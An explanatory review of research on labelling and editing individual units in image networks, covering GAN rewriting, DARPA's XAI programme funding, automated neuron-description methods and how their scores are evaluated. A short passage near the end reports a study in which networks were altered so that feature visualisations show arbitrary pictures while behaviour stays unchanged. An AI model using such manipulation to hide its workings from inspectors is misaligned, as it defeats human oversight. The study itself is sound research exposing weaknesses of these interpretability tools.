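The best evidence for single units comes from a later design, StyleGAN2. Each of its channels has an adjustable number, called a style parameter, that strengthens or weakens the channel across the whole picture. *StyleSpace Analysis* (Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman, 2020) measured which parts of a generated face changed with each parameter. Of the 6,048 parameters that act on activation maps, 1,871 consistently affected one region, most often clothes or hair. Each of these seemed to control a single attribute. For example, separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it was and whether it had an earring.

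Wu and colleagues also compared the style parameters with the generator's other sets of internal numbers, using classifiers for 31 attributes such as grey hair and smiling. They scored how far each number captured only one attribute (disentanglement) and how far each attribute depended on only one number (completeness), with 1 as the maximum. The style parameters scored 0.75 for disentanglement and 0.87 for completeness, compared with 0.31 and 0.21 for the random numbers at the generator's input.

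These results are compatible with those from Progressive GANs, since the shape of an ear is a much narrower concept than a tree. A single channel may be enough to adjust a detail of an existing object, while adding or removing the whole object takes many. Part of the difference may also come from the architectures, which use their channels differently. Wu and colleagues measured the regions that channels affected, but judged by eye whether the effects were meaningful. Among the ten most localised channels for each region, they judged between four and ten to have a meaningful effect.

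### Rewriting a layer's weights

GANpaint changes one picture at a time. In *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020) changed the generator itself so that every new picture would follow a new rule, such as "horses wear hats". In a blog post, Bau (2020) compared the earlier work to editing one record in a database and the later work to editing the program.

The method treats a layer as an associative memory, which stores pairs of keys and values. A key k is the units' activations at one position in the previous layer, such as 512 numbers for the top of a tower. The value v is the pattern that the layer produces around that position. If the layer has 256 output units and 3 by 3 filters, the value has 256 × 9 = 2,304 numbers. Leaving aside ReLU and similar steps, the layer computes v = Wk, where W is its weight matrix. Similar places in different pictures have similar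 keys, so changing the value for one tower top should change tower tops in general.

To replace tower tops with trees, the new weights W₁ must turn the tower-top key k\* into the value for a tree, v\*. They should also change the values for all other keys as little as possible. The solution is

W₁ = W₀ + Λdᵀ, with d = C⁻¹k\*

W₀ is the old table of weights. C is the sum of kkᵀ over many typical keys, and records which units tend to be active together. At a position with key k, the edit adds Λ(d·k) to the output, so the vector d determines which keys the edit affects, and Λ determines what it adds. If d·k is zero, the output doesn't change. The edit is called "rank-one" because every row of the added table is a multiple of d.

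An example with two units shows why C matters. Suppose the first unit is active for stonework and the second for pointed tops, so a plain wall has the key (1, 0) and a tower top has the key (1, 1). If these are the only keys, C has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1), and d is (0, 1). The wall then stays the same because its d·k is 0, and the tower top gets the full change because its d·k is 1. If the edit had used the key (1, 1) itself as d, the wall would have changed half as much as the tower top. A real layer stores far more keys than it has units, so the edit can't leave all the others untouched, but this formula keeps the total error as small as possible.

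Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so the program computes d from the formula and finds Λ by repeated adjustment. The user needs no mathematics. To give horses hats, a user copies a rider's helmet from one generated picture, pastes it onto a horse's head in another, and marks the heads of a few more horses to show where the rule should apply. The edit takes about eight seconds on one graphics card. After this edit, the generator produced horses with hats in many poses and settings, although its training data contained no such horses.

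In a church generator, the team replaced domes with spires and checked 10,000 pictures with a segmentation model. The edit changed 92 per cent of dome pixels as intended and hardly changed anything else. Retraining all the weights on the same examples changed only 41 per cent and altered much more of the rest of the picture. Replacing domes with trees was harder: the edit changed 49 per cent of dome pixels and retraining changed 10 per cent. The edited pictures looked somewhat less realistic, since raters preferred the unedited picture to the one with spires in 64 per cent of comparisons.

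Bau and colleagues also compared rewriting with switching off units. One StyleGAN2 generator had learned to add text like the watermarks on stock photographs. The team marked this text in ten images and found the units that correlated most strongly with it. They then counted visible watermarks in 1,000 images.

| Change to the generator | Watermarks in the middle | Watermarks at the bottom |
|---|---|---|
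| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 units set to zero | 0 | 6 |
| 60 units set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| Rank-one edit | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 units to zero also began to alter the churches, while the rank-one edit changed little apart from the text. The vector d can weight every unit in the layer, so the edit acts along a direction in the previous layer's activations rather than on a chosen set of units. One direction captured the watermarks better than 60 units did, but this was only one kind of object in one generator. The team also chose the units by correlation rather than by their measured effect, so a better choice of units might have narrowed the gap.

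Labelled units remained useful in this work. For the rank-one edit, the team took its clean example from a picture where setting units to zero had removed the watermark. In another experiment, they used window units to add and remove windows in 15 generated kitchens. Adding a window normally also adds reflections to shiny tabletops. The team used the pairs of pictures, with and without windows, to find a rank-one edit that reversed this effect, so that adding a window weakened the reflections.

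Some edits were incomplete. One that removed glasses from faces needed a rank-three change and sometimes left the side pieces behind.

*Rewriting a Deep Generative Model* led to several other editing methods. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) applied the same kind of update to image classifiers. *Rewriting Geometric Rules of a GAN* (Wang, Bau and Zhu, 2022) let users reshape objects by warping a handful of generated pictures, and its method also changed a single layer. Researchers also adapted the idea to change individual facts in language models.

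## Which government programmes paid for the work?

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) supported all three main dissection papers. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), a research agency of the US military, supported the second and third through its Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) programme. That programme began in May 2017, a month after the MIT group published network dissection, so it cannot have paid for the original method.

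### What the papers acknowledge

In their 2017 paper, Bau and colleagues acknowledged an NSF grant to Antonio Torralba and a Vannevar Bush Faculty Fellowship to Aude Oliva, both co-authors. A Defense Department office sponsors the fellowship, and the Office of Naval Research funded Oliva's. Network dissection therefore had defence funding from the start, but not through XAI.

| Source of money | Network dissection, 2017 | GAN dissection, 2018 | Paper on individual units, 2020 |
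|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Grant 1524817 | Grants 1524817 and 1447476 | Grants 1524817 and 1447476 |
| US defence | Vannevar Bush fellowship, N00014-16-1-3116 | DARPA XAI | DARPA XAI, FA8750-18-C0004 |
| Other governments | None named | None named | Spain, Hong Kong |
| Companies and university programmes | MIT Big Data Initiative, Toyota's joint centre with MIT, Google, Amazon, Facebook, NVIDIA | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NVIDIA | MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, NVIDIA |

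Some of the funding listed changed between papers because the authors changed. The papers after 2017 don't list Oliva's fellowship because Oliva was not an author. *GAN Dissection* names the MIT-IBM lab, which three of its authors, including Bau and Torralba, give as one of their affiliations. In 2020, Bau and colleagues list the Spanish grant as Agata Lapedriza's and the Hong Kong grant as Bolei Zhou's.

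NSF grant 1524817 is the only research grant named in all three papers. Its title, "Advancing Visual Recognition with Feature Visualizations", is close to what the group did. NVIDIA also donated hardware for each paper. The acknowledgements don't include how much each funder contributed or which experiments the money paid for.

### What DARPA wanted from XAI

DARPA started planning XAI in 2015 and asked for proposals in August 2016. The call, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), describes the people the programme was meant to help, including two who are not experts in machine learning. One is an intelligence analyst who needs to know why their software has picked out some activity for further investigation. The other is an operator who is testing an autonomous system and has to decide how to use it on future missions.

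Each development team had to build a model that could be explained and an interface that explained it to the user. A separate team would study the psychology of explanation. DARPA suggested three strategies for the models:

- Deep explanation: change deep networks so that they learn features that are easier to explain, or so that they produce explanations themselves.
- Interpretable models: use other kinds of machine learning, whose structure is easier to follow.
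- Model induction: treat a system as a black box and work out a simpler, approximate model from its inputs and outputs.

Unit labelling comes closest to deep explanation. Under that heading, DARPA mentioned existing techniques for "associating semantic concepts with nodes of a deep network", including some for describing events in video, and cited the visualisations by Zeiler and Fergus. So the agency was already interested in linking units to concepts before network dissection came out. Dissection doesn't fit the category perfectly, however, because it describes a network as it is without making it easier to explain.

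David Gunning, the DARPA manager who ran the programme, expected to fund about 8 to 12 development teams at roughly $800,000 to $2 million a year each. Over the planned four years, that would be $3.2 million to $8 million per team. He gave the yearly figures in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016), his slides for a meeting for would-be applicants held the day after the call. DARPA offered contracts and similar agreements, and ruled out grants.

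The programme's main test was whether an explanation helped the person who received it. Gunning's slides list measures such as whether users could predict what the system would do, did their own task better, and trusted the system when they should. In *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, Gunning and Aha describe planned experiments in which some people would do a task with full, partial or no explanations, and others would use a standard system that could not explain itself.

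The dissection papers do not include tests of this kind. Their human raters judged whether a label such as "airplane" fitted the image regions that activated a unit. An analyst deciding whether to trust a flagged photograph would need to know which units affected that result, and whether those units tend to be wrong on such photographs. The 2020 ablation experiments partly address the first question, but the team did not test whether this information helps anyone make a better decision.

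Dissection is more useful to people who build or study networks, as the repair of faulty image generators showed. XAI's aims partly covered this use. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021), written by participants in the programme, describes two aims: to develop technology that explains how advanced systems work, and to provide explanations that make sense to users as well as developers. Dissection contributed mainly to the first aim.

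### MIT's role in the programme

MIT belonged to a team led by Raytheon BBN Technologies, a research company owned by a defence contractor. According to Gunning and Aha, the team was one of 11 development teams and also included the Georgia Institute of Technology and the University of Texas at Austin. Its project, EQUAS (Explainable Question Answering System), answered questions about images and video.

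The XAI contract number in the 2020 paper also appears in *Reframing explanation as an interactive medium* (Ferguson, Batra and colleagues, 2021), the EQUAS team's account of its work. DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory sponsored the contract, which went to Raytheon BBN. Torralba and Bau co-wrote the 2021 paper, which describes EQUAS as a project of three and a half years. EQUAS therefore probably began in late 2017, about a year before *GAN Dissection*.

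Gunning and Aha explain that the original plan for EQUAS included matching individual neurons to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. When those neurons were active, the system could turn their labels into a sentence: "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". Gunning and Aha cite the 2014 study by Zhou and colleagues for this idea, so the project built on earlier work at MIT. Defence Online reported that William Ferguson, who led EQUAS at Raytheon BBN, wanted the system to show enough of its reasoning that "users feel comfortable acting on the system's recommendation".

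The team found this harder than expected. They began with heatmaps, English sentences and lists of feature names. Ferguson and colleagues report that such fixed explanations helped people judge a system's general competence, but helped only slightly in predicting whether it would get a particular question right.

Explanations worked better for teaching. In one experiment, people learned to tell similar bird species apart, and the system gave feedback when they chose the wrong one. Those who saw which small regions distinguished the two species later scored 78.8 per cent, compared with 74.3 per cent for those who saw an ordinary heatmap and 71.1 per cent for those who got no explanation.

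Another experiment tested a general description of a system, which is closer to what dissection provides. The team wrote four rules by hand about when a question-answering system tends to be right. One was that it almost always fails when it has to read letters or numbers. People who had the rules predicted whether the system would be right with 63.9 per cent accuracy, compared with 61.4 per cent for people who did not. The improvement was statistically significant but small. The rules came from the system's answers, not its units, so a description may be useful to users even if it isn't based on knowledge of the network's internals.

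The team also let people correct a classifier that had learned a new type of object from a single image. Users saw five of the classifier's features and chose one for it to treat as strong evidence against the object. Their choice improved the classifier 38 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for a random choice. But wrong choices lowered the F1 score, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, so much that the average gain was only 0.006.

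Ferguson and colleagues eventually concluded that explanations are more useful when people can edit them and the system changes its behaviour in response. One of the seven subprojects they describe is the MIT group's method for rewriting a generator's rules. They cite the paper on that method, but not *Network Dissection* or *GAN Dissection*.

### How DARPA presented dissection

DARPA gave dissection a more prominent place in its own talks. Matt Turek, who took over the management of XAI from Gunning, described the programme in *Explainable AI*, a set of slides from around 2019. One slide is headed "Network dissection" and credited to Raytheon BBN and MIT. The outline of a recorded ACM talk, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, also lists a segment on network dissection.

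Turek's slide cites *GAN Dissection*, but the slide's charts show an AlexNet that recognises scenes. Their counts of fifth-layer detectors match those Bau's thesis gives for the network from the 2017 study. DARPA was therefore illustrating XAI with a result that predates the programme. This may be a citation error, but it shows that a programme's slides are poor evidence of what it paid for.

The slides also summarise early results from the whole programme. Users preferred systems that gave explanations, and explanations sometimes helped them predict what a system would do. Incorrect explanations made things worse. This matters for unit labels, because a unit called "airplane" that also responds to white ellipsoids could mislead someone who relied on its name.

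When the programme ended, Gunning, Vorm and colleagues (2021) reviewed its successes and failures in *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) program*. They list "network and GAN dissection" among the techniques the teams had explored, along with heatmaps, causal models and several others. They also list a detector that learns from one example and uses network dissection to find the most important features. This is apparently the system that people had tried to correct by choosing among five features, with little success.

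The retrospective gives much more space to experiments with users, which involved about 12,700 participants across the programme. Gunning and colleagues conclude that different users need different kinds of explanation. They also found some evidence that training a system to explain itself can improve its performance, although they had initially assumed a trade-off between accuracy and explainability.

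### Did the money shape the research?

XAI may have encouraged the MIT group to move from describing units to changing them. The 2016 call included the hope that users might be able to correct a system's mistakes, and Gunning listed this as "extra credit" in the evaluation. After joining the programme, the group built the drawing program GANpaint and then the tool for rewriting a generator's rules. Ferguson and colleagues present the rewriting tool as a way for users to control a model directly.

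But the group's choice of networks doesn't fit the call very well. DARPA wanted teams to classify events in images, video and other data, or to control simulated autonomous systems, whereas the group studied networks that generate pictures of scenes such as churches and kitchens. *GAN Dissection* gives scientific and practical reasons for the work, such as finding out what causes faulty images and why one design works better than another, and does not mention analysts, operators or trust. Several other funders also supported the paper, and any of them could have paid for the same experiments.

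The MIT group's research may have shaped the plan for EQUAS more than DARPA's funding shaped the research. The group had been labelling units since 2014, and the plan used this existing idea to meet DARPA's request for ways to explain deep networks. The money probably allowed the group to do more, and it brought them into contact with researchers who tested explanations on users, but there is little sign that it changed how they labelled units. The original proposal and the contract's list of promised results would be better evidence than the acknowledgements, because they would show what the group had agreed to do before it did the work.

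The NSF has continued to support this kind of research through the National Deep Inference Fabric, a project led by Bau. Its shared computing facilities let researchers inspect and alter the internal activations of large AI models, including models too big for many university laboratories to run. Like dissection, it is meant for people studying how networks work rather than for the analysts and operators DARPA had in mind.

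## Can labels be written in free text, and how are they tested?

Since 2020, researchers have tried to extend labels beyond network dissection's fixed list of concepts, either by combining those concepts into formulas or by having models write labels in ordinary English. The newer labels often describe the images that activate a unit most strongly, but they still predict little of how the unit responds to images in general. Several of the usual tests do not reveal this weakness.

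### Formulas built from listed concepts

*Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) kept Broden's masks and the IoU score but allowed a label to join several concepts with AND, OR and NOT. One unit, for example, got the label "(water OR river) AND NOT blue". Because Broden has a mask for each concept, a program can combine these masks pixel by pixel into one for the whole formula, then use IoU to compare it with the unit's mask.

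Suppose a unit fires on 5,000 positions, and 3,000 of them are among the 10,000 that show water. The IoU for "water" is 3,000/12,000 = 0.25. If 4,000 of the water positions are blue, but the unit fires on only 200 of those, then "water AND NOT blue" covers 6,000 positions and overlaps with the unit on 2,800. The IoU rises to 2,800/8,200 ≈ 0.34.

Mu and Andreas studied the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, using 1,105 concepts. These allow about 12 billion formulas with just three concepts, far too many to try them all, so they used beam search. The program scores each concept by itself and keeps the ten best. It then joins each of these with every concept on the list, keeps the ten best formulas, and repeats this step up to a maximum length. Each round needs only about 33,000 comparisons, but the search can miss the best formula if the first part of it scores badly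 by itself. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (La Rosa and Gilpin, 2025) presents a later method that is guaranteed to find the best formula.

The mean IoU of the 512 units rose from 0.059 when labels used one concept to 0.099 when they used up to ten. Some increase was certain, because the search can always keep a shorter formula if a longer one is no better. But the formulas also corrected some labels. Network dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. A ten-concept formula raised the IoU to 0.17 and showed that the unit responded to sports fields other than football fields.

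Mu and Andreas then looked at a random sample of 128 units and their formulas. They judged that 40 units (31 per cent) responded to at least some unrelated things. The images for the other 88 had a recognisable theme, but for 28 of these units the words in the formula seemed unrelated. For instance, the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" belonged to a unit that detected vertical rails, which Broden has no label for. A list of unrelated words is therefore weak evidence that a unit responds to unrelated things, and someone still has to look at the images.

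The network tended to be more accurate on images that activated units with a higher IoU (a correlation of 0.31). In a second network, which predicts whether one sentence follows from another, the correlation was −0.60. Its most easily described units responded to superficial clues, such as the word "sleeping".

These formulas, like network dissection's labels, cover only a unit's strongest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco, 2023) divides each unit's activations into five ranges and searches for a separate formula for each. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) extends the search to concepts outside a fixed list.

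### Descriptions in ordinary English

Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, dropped the list altogether. Their program, MILAN, writes a phrase for each unit. It represents the unit by the 15 images that activate it most, with the active regions marked, and looks for the description d with the highest score for this set of images E:

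score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

p(d | E) is the probability that a person would describe these regions with d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would use d for any unit. With λ = 1, the score is the pointwise mutual information between the description and the images, which is how much more likely the description becomes once one has seen them. That setting produced awkward English, because it penalises common words such as "the", so the team used λ = 0.2.

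Subtracting the second term favours specific descriptions. Suppose people would call a set of images "water" with probability 0.10 and "splashes of water" with probability 0.04. An ordinary captioning program would choose "water". But if people use "water" for 5 per cent of all units and "splashes of water" for 0.02 per cent, the scores are about −1.70 and −1.52, so "splashes of water" has the higher score.

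Both probabilities come from models trained on human descriptions. The team collected 60,000 descriptions by showing each unit's top images to three Mechanical Turk workers, for about 20,000 units from seven networks.

MILAN scored 0.31 to 0.38 on an automatic measure of how similar its descriptions were to ones people had written, when tested on networks whose descriptions it had not learned from. Network dissection scored 0.21 to 0.25, and the logical formulas scored 0.01 to 0.03. The comparison favours MILAN, because it learned to write the kind of phrases that people had written. Its mistakes included calling brass instruments "noodle dishes" and describing a unit that responded to both dog faces and cupcakes without mentioning the cupcakes.

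Hernandez and colleagues considered practical uses a better test than agreement with people. In one experiment, they trained a classifier on ten kinds of object and printed the correct name in the corner of half the training images. On test images with random names, usually wrong, accuracy was 58.8 per cent, compared with 69.9 per cent on images without them. MILAN described 300 of the 1,024 units examined as responding to text, words or letters. Removing 13 of these raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points. The team used the images with random names to decide how many units to remove, and when they did not, the gain was 3.1 points. When they ignored the descriptions and chose from all units by the same procedure, accuracy rose by less than 1 point, so the descriptions helped them find the units responsible.

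They also used MILAN to check 12 classifiers trained on a version of ImageNet with blurred faces. These classifiers still had 142 units that responded to faces, compared with 213 in equivalent classifiers trained on the ordinary images. A few responded mainly to women's faces or to Asian faces.

### Scoring words with an image-text model

MILAN needs thousands of human descriptions of units. *CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) avoids the need for these by using CLIP, a model already trained to match images with captions. CLIP turns any image or text into a list of numbers, and the lists for an image and a text are similar when the text fits the image.

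CLIP-Dissect works in three steps:

1. CLIP compares every word in a vocabulary with every image in a collection. The images need no labels, and the vocabulary can be, for example, the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The program runs the same images through the network under study and records each unit's average activation on each image.
3. Each unit gets the word whose CLIP scores best match the unit's activations.

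The third step depends heavily on how one measures the match. In the method that worked best, each image x has a weight w for how likely it is to be an example of what the unit responds to. The weight falls from 0.998 for the unit's top image to 0.97 for its hundredth, and is zero for the rest. The program multiplies the following term over all the images:

1 + w(p(t | x) − 1)

Here p(t | x) is the probability that CLIP gives word t for image x. An image with zero weight contributes a factor of 1. If CLIP gives the word a probability of 0.5 for the unit's top image, that image contributes a factor of about 0.5. The program takes the logarithm of the product and, like MILAN, subtracts a term that measures how well the word fits other units.

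To test this on units with a known meaning, Oikarinen and Weng used the output layer of a ResNet-50, where each unit stands for one ImageNet category. The method chose the right name from 1,000 category names for 95 per cent of the units, but for only 15.9 per cent when they measured the match with plain cosine similarity. Hidden units are harder, and when Oikarinen and Weng judged the labels of 500 chosen at random, they found a good match for 65.5 per cent.

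The method is also fast, labelling five layers of the ResNet-50 in under four minutes, compared with 55 minutes for MILAN and more than four hours for network dissection. But because it averages each activation map, it loses information about where in the image a unit responds, which makes simple local patterns harder to identify.

CLIP-Dissect can name things that none of its images show. Using a collection without dogs, it labelled 46 of 118 output units for dogs with the correct breed. It must have relied on similarities between the units' responses to other images and CLIP's scores for those images. This is useful when the right images are missing, but it also means that a label can be specific without direct evidence.

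### An agent that runs experiments

All these methods produce a label from a single examination of a unit's responses. A person would check a first guess. If a unit's top images all show dogs on grass, for example, they could show the network a dog indoors and grass without a dog, and see whether the unit still responds.

MAIA automates this kind of checking. In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) equipped a model that handles both images and text with tools to find the images that most activate a unit, generate new images, edit existing ones and summarise results. The agent forms a hypothesis about the unit, runs an experiment to test it and revises it, repeating this cycle before it gives a description. On the project page, Shaham and colleagues say they wanted to go beyond programs such as MILAN, which they consider tools for "one-shot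 hypothesis generation" that often lack precision.

The experiments make MAIA much more expensive. When another team ran it with GPT-4o in 2025, describing 100 units cost about $65 for a ResNet-50 and $116 for a vision transformer, a newer type of network without convolutional layers. At the ResNet-50 rate, a layer of 2,048 units would cost about $1,300. *AnyBottle* (2026) still describes MAIA as impractical for dictionaries with thousands of entries, but affordable once a researcher has narrowed the entries to a handful.

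### Ways to test a label

In the oldest test, people judge whether a label fits a unit's top images. A label can pass this test and still have very low recall, as with the butterfly unit studied by Gale and colleagues.

A second test measures how well the label predicts the unit's activation across its whole range. For every image in a collection, a person or a model decides whether the label applies, and the tester calculates the correlation between these answers and the activations. The correlation is high only if the unit responds strongly to most images that fit the label and weakly to most others.

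A third test, *CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024), uses an image generator to make pictures of whatever the label names, then compares the unit's activations on these pictures with its activations on a control set of other images. It reports two scores. The area under the curve (AUC) is the probability that a randomly chosen picture of the label activates the unit more than a randomly chosen control image does, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The mean activation difference (MAD) compares the unit's average activations on the two sets. CoSy works for any label that the generator can draw and needs no outlines or human ratings.

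### Which scores fail simple checks?

By 2025, researchers were using so many scores to test labels that their results were hard to compare. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) collected 18 of these scores and checked whether each one distinguished a correct label from one that was too broad or too narrow.

Their example of the problem is a unit that responds to pets. The test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the unit is active only for the dogs and the cat.

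| Label | Precision: active images that fit the label | Recall: images fitting the label that are active | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Precision alone can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", and recall alone can't distinguish it from "dog". Only IoU picks out the right answer. (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng swap the names "precision" and "recall", because they treat the label as a prediction of the activation. The table uses the terms as Agrawal and colleagues did.)

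Their two checks apply this idea to real units. Both start with a label that fits the unit well and a list of the images it applies to. The missing labels test removes about half of these images from the list at random, as if the label were too narrow. The extra labels test adds about as many random images as the list already had, as if the label were too broad. A sound score should fall in both cases. The table shows the share of units for which selected scores fell noticeably.

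| Score | After removing labels | After adding labels |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 98.7% | 0% |
| Recall | 45.7% | 99.8% |
| AUC, label predicts activation | 95.0% | 59.2% |
| AUC, activation predicts label (as in CoSy) | 52.8% | 99.99% |
| MAD | 59.8% | 99.3% |
| Correlation, top and random images only | 87.8% | 60.3% |
| Correlation, all images | 99.4% | 99.9% |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% |

A score passed if it fell for more than 90 per cent of units in both tests, and did the same for simulated units that matched a concept perfectly. Only five passed: IoU, correlation over all images, cosine similarity, the F1 score and the area under the precision-recall curve. Network dissection's 2017 score is IoU, so it passed, but the human check in the same paper fails because it measures only precision.

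Most failures occur because concepts are rare. Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 100,000 images, and its label fits exactly those 100. If the tester wrongly applies the label to 100 other images, half of the labelled images don't activate the unit, and the IoU drops from 1 to 0.5. But 99.9 per cent of the images that don't activate the unit are still correctly unlabelled, so the first kind of AUC in the table falls only from 1 to 0.9995, too little to notice.

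CoSy's scores have the opposite weakness. If someone labels the pet unit "dog", every generated picture shows a dog and the unit responds to all of them, so the label can get a perfect score although it leaves out cats. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng argue that this affects any test based on generated images, because the tester knows what the prompt asked for but has no complete list of the images that fit the label. This is especially serious for units that respond to several unrelated things, since a label that names only one of them can still score very well.

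Passing the two checks doesn't guarantee that a score is good, so the team also tested how well each score identified the correct label for units with a known function, such as output units. Correlation did best, and most of the other scores that passed both checks also did well.

### How well do current labels predict a unit?

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) used correlation and human raters to compare five methods. Asking three people about every image in ImageNet's validation set would have cost about $600 for each unit and label. They cut this to $0.72 by choosing 90 images per unit, mostly ones that activated it strongly and probably fitted the label, and correcting for this choice in the calculation. They estimated which images fitted with SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, and combined these estimates with two raters'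 answers.

The study covered 100 random units from a late layer of a ResNet-50 and 100 from a vision transformer, both trained on ImageNet. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) later used CoSy to test several of the same methods and a new one of their own. Together, the two studies show how much the choice of score matters, although they used different sets of networks.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings, 2025 | CoSy AUC, 2026 |
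|---|---|---|
| Linear Explanations, one concept | 0.195 | not tested |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.160 | 0.84 |
| MAIA | 0.125 | not tested |
| INVERT (best-fitting dataset category) | 0.122 | 0.82 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (a language model summarises captions) | 0.120 | 0.76 |
| LINE | not tested | 0.95 |

The labels look very good by CoSy's measure, but even the best single-concept method reaches a correlation of only 0.195, which means that the label accounts for about 4 per cent of the variation in the unit's activation. Some of the shortfall comes from the test, because raters made mistakes in about 13 per cent of their answers and a yes-or-no label can't reproduce differences in activation strength among the images that fit it. But the labels also leave out a great deal. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest that most methods do badly because they describe only the strongest activations, which makes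 the labels too specific.

The team was surprised that MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than simpler methods. Some of their descriptions were very accurate, but the quality varied more from unit to unit. MAIA ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, and current models might make better use of the same tools. The research group that ran the study had also developed the two methods with the highest correlations. Linear Explanations still came first on both networks when the team left SigLIP's estimates out of the final ratings, although SigLIP had still helped to choose the images.

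*Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2024) does better still when it describes a unit with a weighted sum of several concepts, such as 2.7 × dog + 1.5 × cat. This sum predicts strong responses to dogs and weaker ones to cats. The method fits the weights to the unit's whole range of activations. Its predictions reached a correlation with actual activations of 0.38 on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and 0.44 on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, about twice as high as earlier methods. The ResNet-50 explanations used between four and five concepts on average. These correlations may be too high, because SigLIP was used both to supply the concepts and to determine which images fitted them. Even a correlation of 0.44 accounts for only about 19 per cent of the variation in activations.

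In the same comparison, network dissection's correlation on the ResNet-50 was 0.12, lower than CLIP-Dissect's 0.19, probably because Broden lacks the animal species that matter in ImageNet. On the scene network, where Broden's vocabulary fits better, the scores were closer, at 0.20 for network dissection and 0.22 for CLIP-Dissect. Free choice of words therefore seems to help most when the fixed list doesn't suit the network.

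LINE, the method with the highest CoSy score, improves a label through trial and error. It starts with a scored list of ten ImageNet categories, five that activate the unit strongly and five random ones. A small language model uses the list to propose a new concept, and an image generator makes five pictures of it. The concept's score is the unit's average activation on these pictures. After ten rounds, the language model also proposes a more general concept that summarises the best three. One unit's label changed from "pool table" to "weightlifting". For about a quarter of the units, the language model had proposed the chosen label.

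This procedure searches for almost exactly the kind of label that scores well on CoSy, and both used the same image generator. When Zaigrajew and colleagues gave LINE a different generator, its CoSy score fell but stayed above those of the other methods. They also measured correlation over whole image collections, using SigLIP to evaluate the labels. LINE had the highest average correlation, but it was only 0.047, and Describe-and-Dissect scored higher on both networks trained on Places365. These correlations aren't comparable with the earlier ones. For example, CLIP-Dissect scored 0.033 on a late layer of a ResNet-50 in this study and 0.19 in the earlier study, probably because the two teams used SigLIP's output differently.

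Zaigrajew and colleagues also tested some labels by editing photographs. Removing the volcano from a picture reduced the activation of a "volcano" unit to almost zero, and removing a steam train did the same for another unit. This shows that each unit was responding to the named object in those pictures, or to something removed along with it. The editing program sometimes failed to remove the object or introduced new faults, so a failed test does not prove a label wrong.

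Neuroscientists have used generated images in a similar way. In *Letting the neural code speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) used models that predict neurons' responses to write descriptions of what activates and what suppresses neurons in macaque visual cortex. In area V4, images generated from the activating descriptions drove 96.1 per cent of neurons above the 95th percentile of their responses to natural images. Images from the suppressing descriptions drove 97.6 per cent below the 5th percentile. For random images, the figure was about 10 per cent. Testing both ends of the range is more demanding than testing only the top, but it still shows only that the description is enough to produce an extreme response. Other images may produce one too.

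### Do pictures work better than words?

If a short phrase leaves out so much, people might understand a unit better from images alone. In *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel tested how well people understand units this way. According to Oikarinen and colleagues, raters saw the images that activated a unit most and least, then predicted whether a new image would activate it strongly. Units in larger networks, or in networks trained on more images, were no easier to understand. None of the modern networks tested was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a design from 2014.

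This is evidence against the hope that units would become clearer as networks improved. However, the test concerns the extremes of a unit's range, and Oikarinen, Yan and Weng consider its score closely related to AUC, which failed their extra labels test. A person can score well with too broad an idea of what the unit responds to.

Researchers also use artificial images called feature visualisations, which a program adjusts step by step to activate a unit as strongly as possible. These images can activate a unit very strongly with patterns that mean nothing to people. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that one such program often produced higher activations than LINE, but its images contained visual noise that LINE's did not.

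Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues showed in *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) that feature visualisations can be misleading. They altered networks so that the visualisations showed arbitrary pictures while the networks processed ordinary photographs as before. Someone who inspected only the visualisations could not have detected the change. They also found that the layers of unaltered networks process visualisations very differently from photographs, so a visualisation that strongly excites a unit may be a poor guide to what the unit does with real pictures.

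## What did circuit research take from unit labelling?

Circuit researchers read the weights between a network's units to try to explain how it computes its answers. Chris Olah began this work in 2018 and started publishing it in 2020 with colleagues at the AI company OpenAI. The MIT studies gave the project published examples of units that seemed to stand for concepts, but most of its methods came from elsewhere. Unit labelling also influenced later research through David Bau, who moved from labelling units to editing image generators, and then to editing facts in language models.

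### Drawing an image that excites a unit

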